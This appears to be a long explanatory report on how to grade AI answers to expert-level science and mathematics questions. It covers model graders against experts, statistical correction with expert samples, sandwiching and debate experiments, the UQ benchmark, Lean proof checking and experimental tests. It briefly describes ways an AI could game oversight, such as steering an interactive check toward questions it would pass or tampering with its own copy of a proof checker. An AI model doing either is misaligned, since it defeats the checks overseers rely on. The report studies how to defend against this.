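The gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in cost. In an analysis that used three runs of the model grader, its error was 5.3 percentage points lower than the assistants'. After controlling for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.1, and was no longer statistically significant. With only three assistants, one poor grader can change their average error a lot. On the essays, a 3-point gap remained significant after the same adjustment.

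The biology answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. A current model's mistakes are likely to be subtler and better presented, so both kinds of grader might do worse on them. The study is good evidence that a model can replace non-experts who apply an expert's rubric to answers like Mistral-7B's, but it didn't test whether a model can replace the expert.

### Model graders against mathematicians

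Proofs are a harder test because one false step can invalidate everything after it. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared seven model graders with 48 experts on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics, each attempted by five models. The experts graded proofs only in areas where they had published. They spent more than 1,000 hours grading, or about 45 minutes per proof.

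The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, which allowed a minor gap in the explanation but no error in the reasoning. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. For every 1,000 proofs, the published rates imply these results for three of the model graders:

| Grader | Proofs passed | False passes | False fails | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 | 83% |
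| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 | 73% |

The number of proofs DeepSeek-V3 passed was the closest to the experts' 677, but only because many of its false passes and false fails cancelled out. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed.

GPT-5.2 Pro's average error was 0.13, close to GPT-4.1's on the biology questions. A grader can therefore have a small average error and still pass many bad answers. Some of these false passes were near misses, because an answer fails with an expert score of 0.75 but passes with a model score of 0.9.

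One proof had to show that a certain operation leaves every fraction unchanged, but it assumed this in its reasoning. The expert gave it half marks because the argument was circular. All seven model graders missed the flaw, and several, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the proof full marks. The main step of another proof was a false formula, but Claude Opus 4.5 praised the set-up and awarded 0.75.

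With the same error rates, a pass would be less reliable on harder problems. If only 20% of the proofs were correct, about 62% of those that GPT-5.2 Pro passed would be wrong. The errors would also shrink the measured differences between models. GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of correct proofs and 38% of incorrect ones, so a ten-point difference in accuracy would appear as about five points.

The bias depends on the subject, so an evaluator can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick graded 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4 graded 0.15 too low, probably because it penalised routine steps that the experts took for granted.

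A more specific rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' scores under the rubric the experts used, and at 0.67 under one modelled on course requirements.

All these graders date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones should catch more errors. But they can still be misled, as Claude Fable 5 was when researchers gave it incorrect answer keys to physics problems.

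### What specialists notice

Model graders and specialists can also judge answers by different criteria. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay people for each field compared the same pairs of answers.

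| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Chance agreement would be 50%, so GPT-4 was roughly halfway between chance and the rate at which experts agreed with one another. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points.

The written reasons help explain the gap. The specialists objected to harmful advice, such as telling people which disorder they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and favoured the more detailed answer. Szymanski and colleagues plausibly suggest that GPT-4 resembled lay people because developers train models mostly on lay people's ratings, but they did not test this explanation.

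Similar problems appeared in law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking a Polish qualifying exam for members of a national appeal body. Some of their written judgments could have looked professional to non-experts, but the examiners found serious failings. When another model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks.

A model grader may also be unable to answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders are unreliable on such questions. Its data include long answers to finance questions, such as how three ways of accounting for one company's stake in another differ. A model grader without a reference answer is therefore in much the same position as a non-expert, though it was trained on far more text than the non-expert has read. It is likely to fail on the hardest questions, where the evaluator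 most needs help.

### Correcting the score with a few expert grades

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader that agrees with experts on 85% of answers can still make a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. The grader could therefore rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores were more than 30 points apart.

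The ranking can even reverse. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Models A and B both get those 80 right. Of the 20 questions the grader gets wrong, A answers 5 correctly and B answers 15 correctly. The grader marks those correct answers wrong and marks the models' mistakes right, because they match its own. A therefore scores 95% and B scores 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

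An evaluator can correct such errors by having an expert grade a random sample of the answers. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, and its simplest form is

estimated accuracy = average model grade + average of (expert grade − model grade)

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The first average covers the answers that only the model grader marked, and the second covers the sample that both marked.

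The method works with any cheap grader. In an earlier example, a non-expert grader scored a model at 82.5% when its true accuracy was 50%. Suppose an expert regrades 100 of the model's answers and passes 51, while the non-expert passed 83 of the same 100. The correction is −32 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 82.5% to 50.5%.

The corrected score is right on average, but it still depends on which answers the expert happened to grade. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. An expert and a model grader both mark 100 answers, and the model grader marks another 2,000. The two disagree on 15% of answers, with equal numbers of false passes and false fails. The expert grades alone have a standard error of

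√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 points

and the combined estimate has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000 + 0.15 / 100) = 4.0 points

The evaluator would need about 148 expert grades to reach that precision without the model grader. At 45 minutes per grade and $90 an hour, the extra 48 grades would cost $3,240. At the price RAND paid for GPT-4.1, the model grades would cost about $7.

The simple formula can also make the estimate worse. If the two graders disagreed on 25% of answers, the standard error would be 5.1 points, and the evaluator would get a better estimate by ignoring the model grader. If they disagreed on 15% but the model grader marked only 100 extra answers, the standard error would be 6.2 points.

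A refined version avoids this by giving the model grades less weight when they are less informative. In the example with 2,000 extra answers, the best weight is about 0.65. The standard error then falls to 3.6 points, the same as about 182 expert grades would give.

A shortage of questions may be a bigger obstacle than the formula. The extra model grades are cheap only if 2,000 more questions and their rubrics already exist. ProfBench has 80 tasks, and the public part of FrontierScience has 60 research problems.

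### Why more model grades cannot replace experts

Even an unlimited number of model grades would help only so much. Let ρ be the correlation between the model's grades and the expert's. Dorner and colleagues prove that the model grades can multiply the value of each expert grade by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds for any unbiased method that uses only the grades, provided the grades are pass-or-fail and the answers are sampled at random. In the example above, ρ is about 0.69, so 100 expert grades could never be worth more than about 190.

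Dorner and colleagues also prove that the multiplier cannot exceed two if the model grader agrees with experts at least half the time but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because the grader's 85% agreement is higher than the tested model's 60% accuracy. But that condition may well hold when an older model grades a newer one.

The table applies the formula to several cases. The third row uses the QEDBench results for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the other rows assume equal numbers of false passes and false fails.

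| Accuracy of the tested model | Agreement between grader and expert | Most that 100 expert grades can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 506 |
| 60% | 85% | 190 |
| 68% | 82% | 148 |
| 90% | 85% | 103 |

The model grader in the last row agrees with the expert as often as the one in the second row, but it is almost useless. When 90% of answers are correct, a grader that passed everything would agree with the expert 90% of the time. A model grader that helped test last year's models may therefore add very little to testing this year's.

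Dorner and colleagues found little improvement in practice either. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading 2024 models graded a much weaker model.

The factor-of-two limit may not apply when grading is much easier than answering. A good rubric or reference answer can make grading that much easier, because the grader no longer has to solve the problem. The first row of the table shows how much this could help. An evaluator may therefore have to spend more expert time on rubrics to reduce the expert time needed for grading.

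Every new model also needs its own expert grades, because the model grader's bias may differ from one model to the next. At the rates above, 100 grades would cost $6,750 per model. The graded answers must be a random sample of all the answers. The institute's check of passed answers was a good way to find false passes, but it could not have corrected the overall score.

The evaluator can't calculate the correction for questions that no available expert can grade. Researchers can still measure a model grader's errors on questions with known answers, as Nie and colleagues did for the model graders in UQ, but those error rates may not hold for questions that nobody has answered.

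## What can be done when no expert is available or nobody knows the answer?

Correcting a cheap grader's score with a sample of expert grades requires an expert. When none is available, an evaluator can give non-experts enough help to grade in the expert's place. For some questions, the evaluator can also use a test that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, such as a computer-checked proof or an experiment.

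### Testing whether help works

Researchers can test whether help makes non-experts reliable only on questions whose answers they can look up afterwards. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and stop when they are satisfied. Experts then judge how well they did, and the researchers try again with a better method. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could tell the non-experts that they had failed on a question beyond every expert.

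Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version in which people chatted with a model that often made mistakes. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, and another five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. The researchers checked these responses against recorded answers instead of asking experts.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
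|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but not as well as experts. The table leaves out one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%) and so hardly counted as a non-expert. The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which an evaluator without an answer key could not show them. They improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the test, so seeing the answers probably made little difference.

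### Why it matters whether a claim can be traced

The model raised individual accuracy by 28 points on the stories but only 18 on the exams. With the model, people averaged 75% confidence and 77% accuracy on the stories. On the exams, they went from slightly underconfident without the model to overconfident with it, averaging 80% confidence and 75% accuracy. The four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 exam questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

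The participants' notes suggest why. For a story, they could ask the model for a quotation and search the text for it, or search for any specific detail in a paraphrase, such as a "radium gun". The exam questions came with no text to search. Participants restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself, but they still accepted some false claims because the claims sounded plausible. Repeating a question can expose a guess, but a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it every time.

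Non-experts can check only some claims in graduate-level science against a single passage. In the tunnelling example, a non-expert with the right page of Keller and Osei could see that the factor of 5.2 was for manganese, but no single passage would show that the "standard argument" was wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known upper limit on the share of false claims it lets through. If each check lets through at most 30% of false claims and the checks are independent, four checks together would let through at most 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The limit must still hold when the model's replies influence which question comes next, or the model could steer the conversation towards checks it would pass. Choosing the checks also takes expertise. In the field theory problem at the start, the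 wrong formula would have passed a check against the simplest diagram but failed one against the second-simplest.

### Debate and written critiques

Debate, proposed by Irving and others in 2018, is meant to expose a model's errors to someone who could not find them alone. It relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In the common simultaneous version, each copy writes an argument without seeing the other's, then reads the other's argument and replies, usually for a few rounds.

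Suppose one debater argues that a factor of 5.2 rules out tunnelling because it is below 7. The other replies that 7 is roughly the most chemists expect without tunnelling, so a lower factor is possible with or without it. A judge who knows no chemistry can follow that reasoning. But if the first debater insists that tunnelling always pushes the factor above 7, the judge has to decide whom to believe about the chemistry.

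A simpler method is a written critique, in which one model lists the faults in an answer and the grader checks each one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a single critique provided most of the benefit of debate on coding and logic tasks. The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Critics can also object to correct work, as the model graders with false answer keys did when they marked correct steps in physics solutions as errors.

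*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Parrish and others (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories. Michael and others (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judges could not see, and judges were then more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who argued for one answer. Many errors with a human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out. Khan and others (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Kenton and others (2024) used tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a model judge answering alone.

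The comparison with a single adviser favors debate because the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed that adviser would score 50%, but would score 90% with an adviser that gave its own answer and was right 90% of the time. *Confirmation bias* used this harder comparison, with an adviser that gave its own answer, in two studies with human judges. Overall, judges who received structured help did no better than those who consulted a strong model. As of July 2025, the researchers behind that paper knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with such a method than by asking a leading model for its honest answer.

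### Recent results on scientific claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested less familiar topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). They recruited 507 non-experts for five experiments. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic.

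With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which implies that 38 of 92 people were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. With a single adviser assigned one of the two answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Debate changed minds in the right direction, but 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

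Combining several people's choices helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judgements were also more reliable when people were confident. Those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all judgements.

When language models judged the same topics, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even before reading a debate, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the people were after reading one, so most of them would have done better to ask it directly. Asking a model directly is less useful for graduate-level questions that the leading models get wrong.

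Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2025 research that compared several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one in games. Debate was the most successful method for a given gap in ability, but all the methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Five hundred unanswered questions

With the questions in these experiments, researchers could look up who was right. UQ, the benchmark of unanswered questions introduced earlier, has no answers to look up. Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and reduced them in stages:

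| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions | About 3,000,000 |
| After rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| After screening by language models | 7,685 |
| After human review | 500 |

The rules kept only questions that were at least two years old, had attracted interest and had no answers at all. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and o4-mini assessed both the question and the attempt. A question stayed in the set if o4-mini rated it clear, solvable in principle and objective, and estimated at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o was right and at most a 70% chance that an expert could solve it. People chose the final set, which includes 395 science questions, mostly in mathematics. Some may have gone unanswered because few people tried them, so an old question is not necessarily hard.

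### Grading answers without a key

Nie and colleagues built model graders, which they call validators, on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding one. They tested this on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. The 65% is weak evidence for the assumption, because most of those answers were wrong and a grader that failed all of them would have scored roughly 80%. Better evidence is that accuracy at checking rose faster than accuracy at answering as models got stronger.

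The main validator puts each answer through three stages:

1. Consistency: the model works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one.
2. Facts and logic: the model looks for factual errors, faulty arithmetic and invalid reasoning.
3. Correctness: the model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

At each stage the model gives three separate verdicts, and the answer advances only if all three are favourable. An answer therefore needs nine favourable verdicts to pass all three stages. Even the most precise version, the combination of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier, reached only 40% precision at 25% recall.

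Extra checks did not reliably help. When Nie and colleagues lengthened the o3 version from three rounds to five, precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%. The extra rounds rejected more correct answers without removing enough wrong ones.

The ranking of models also depended on the validator. Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one of six validators, and only the strongest validator reproduced the true order. Nobody knows the true order on unsolved questions, so an evaluator can't confirm that the strongest validator still ranks models correctly. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by answers that people have verified.

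### What happened to UQ

Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked answers to 91 of the 144 questions on which a model had passed the validator, and found ten correct. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, statistics, programming and retrocomputing. Wrong answers are easier to confirm than correct ones, so they were probably more common among the 91 than among the other 53. The total number of correct answers could be anywhere from 10 out of 144 (7%), if none of the 53 unchecked questions was answered correctly, to 63 (44%), if all of them were.

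We should expect a low success rate when correct answers are rare. On the exam questions, the three-round o3 validator passed about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. At those rates, if only 4% of the answers to unsolved questions were correct, about one in ten of the answers it passed would be correct.

UQ depends on volunteers to check the answers that pass its validator, and progress appears to have stalled. In a June 2026 copy of the website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* lists nine models and still only ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the most answers that passed the validator, 88, but no person had verified any of them. The latest news item was from August 2025. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticises UQ for ambiguous questions, unreliable validators and its need for community involvement. The count of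 ten is therefore a poor measure of what current models can solve.

Newer graders do better on proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which breaks a proof down and uses a trained validator to judge possible errors. Researchers tested it on 94 solutions to First Proof problems with a deliberately weak model, GPT-OSS-120B. When allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, OSVerify caught 62% of invalid ones and missed the other 38%. Voting among 16 ordinary verdicts caught 36%, and a single model grader could meet the 5% limit only by passing every proof.

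Another approach, described in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), is to have a model use a proposed solution while answering related questions whose answers are known. A correct method should help more than a faulty one. On 630 solutions that people had already checked, this approach ranked answers better than the alternatives tested. But experts still had to write the related questions and reference solutions, at about $600 per set. The approach also requires related questions that someone can answer, and a wrong solution might help with those if its error matters only in the original problem.

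### Letting a computer check the proof

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need to judge whether a proof is convincing. FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives AI systems 68 open problems and requires a Lean proof that each conjecture is true or false. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves the exact statement supplied and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It also has Lean check the proof again from scratch, so an AI system can't pass by tampering with its own copy of the software. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none.

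When Lean checks a proof, someone still has to make sure that the statement being proved is right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. In a benchmark that accepts disproofs, a model could "solve" the problem with that one-line counterexample.

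Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper, for example, announced a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covered only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that the check covered the conjecture.

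Checking the statement can itself be a large job. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has expert-reviewed definitions but lacks many that researchers need. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The job is much easier when Mathlib already has the statement. After an internal model at Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparison program confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's own.

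Very little of chemistry or biology can be written as proofs that Lean can check. Lean could confirm that a reaction rate follows from a set of equations, but not that a real catalyst obeys them. Even in mathematics, a model with a correct argument may fail because it would first have to rebuild standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

### Answers that anyone can test

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, someone could disprove the Jacobian conjecture by giving a set of polynomials with a certain property and two different inputs that produce the same output. A computer can check the property and the outputs, regardless of how the polynomials were found.

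Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems, each with its own program for checking solutions. If the program accepts a solution, a mathematician must still confirm it before it counts towards the headline result. Writing the programs also takes expert time, and Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

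A program that checks examples can't show that no example exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, and a model that correctly concluded this about one of them would still fail it. Numerical checks are also limited, since a formula that matches the first 50 digits of a number is probably right but not proven.

Programs that check answers also need maintenance. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, where AI agents compete on mathematical problems and public code checks their submissions. People audit the code by hand and update it when an agent's submission exposes a gap.

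Cryptography has a particularly clear test, because an attack either recovers a secret key or doesn't. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, developed by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published code can generate fresh keys for HAWK-256, the smallest version, and try the attack on them, so a sceptic could test it on a key that did not exist when the model found the attack. Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work needed from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack remained impractical for the larger versions, so nobody could confirm the estimates of the work needed there by running it.

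### Asking nature

When nobody knows the answer, an experiment can provide it. If a model predicts how much deuterium will slow a reaction, for example, a chemist can measure the slowdown. The prediction has to be specific, and the model has to make it before anyone publishes the result. Yes-or-no predictions are easy to guess, so the evaluator needs several. Someone guessing at random on 20 of them would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

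The measurement still has to be interpreted. A factor of 5.2 at both 25 °C and 60 °C would contradict the simplest theory without tunnelling, but it would not prove that hydrogen tunnels. For instance, the slowest step of the reaction might change with temperature. A chemist would have to think of such alternatives and design further experiments to rule them out.

A failed experiment is also ambiguous. If a model's plan for making a compound produces nothing, the plan may be wrong or the technician may have let moisture into the flask. Repeating the experiment helps rule out accidents, but a sound plan could still fail every time if it leaves out a detail that any specialist would supply. A successful experiment shows that the plan worked, but not that the model's explanation was correct.

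### When the proof is right but its meaning is unclear

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, published on 30 November 2026, show how much judgement can still be needed after a computer has checked a proof. Lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers, relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some systems, including the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use grids with extra algebraic structure to be more efficient. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure, and Anthropic released the proofs in Lean.

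A panel of cryptographers assessed what the results meant for the standards in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm's running time, ignoring some smaller factors, is

n^(c·log n)

where n is the size of each structured component and c is a constant when the number of components is fixed. For large n, this grows much more slowly than the running times of earlier attacks. But a result about growth doesn't tell a bank whether its encryption is safe, because everything depends on c.

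ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, so the formula gives 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). The stated growth rate is consistent with both c = 1, where the attack would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, few enough to alarm cryptographers, and c = 16, where it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, more than any computer could ever carry out.

The panel therefore had to estimate how much computation the attack would need against the actual standards, partly with the help of AI models. It concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, making the new attack much slower against them than attacks already known. More secure versions of the standards add components but keep n at 256, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows.

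The panel expected the attack to improve soon, but did not know whether improvements would make the standards easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest practical security level and combining systems based on different mathematics. These are judgements about future research and the risks of waiting, so they have no Lean proof. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that deployed systems needed no immediate change, but expected the implications to take weeks or months to work out.

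Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. The panel considered this, together with new proofs supporting those systems, meaningful evidence that the systems are secure. But the value of a failed search depends on how thorough it was, so the panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

A non-expert could have confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and still misunderstood the result. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that news coverage described the result as cracking advanced encryption, and that formal correctness does not establish every claim in the accompanying papers.

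### Questions that remain out of reach

Many questions in graduate-level science still need an informed reader to judge the answers. For some questions, several explanations fit the available data and the task is to say which is best, as with high-temperature superconductors. A new experiment might eventually distinguish between the explanations, but a grader has to assess the answer with the evidence available now.

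Other questions concern events that nobody can repeat, such as how life began or what caused a particular mass extinction. Laboratory work can show that a proposed chemical route to life is possible, but not that life began that way. Some questions would need experiments that take decades, cost too much or are unsafe. For example, nobody should release a modified plant into the wild just to test a model's prediction that the plant's pollen would not spread.

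Choosing an experiment is also hard to grade, because running one design doesn't show whether another would have answered the question sooner or more convincingly. An automatic check can't measure the importance of a result either. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

An evaluator who cannot judge a whole answer can often check parts of it. For an answer about superconductors, a non-expert could confirm that the cited papers exist, trace each measurement to its source and rerun the calculations. The proposed explanation might still be wrong even if the answer passes all of these checks. The evaluator can mark the explanation as ungraded and save it with its date and the evidence available at the time, so that someone can grade it if a decisive experiment is ever done.
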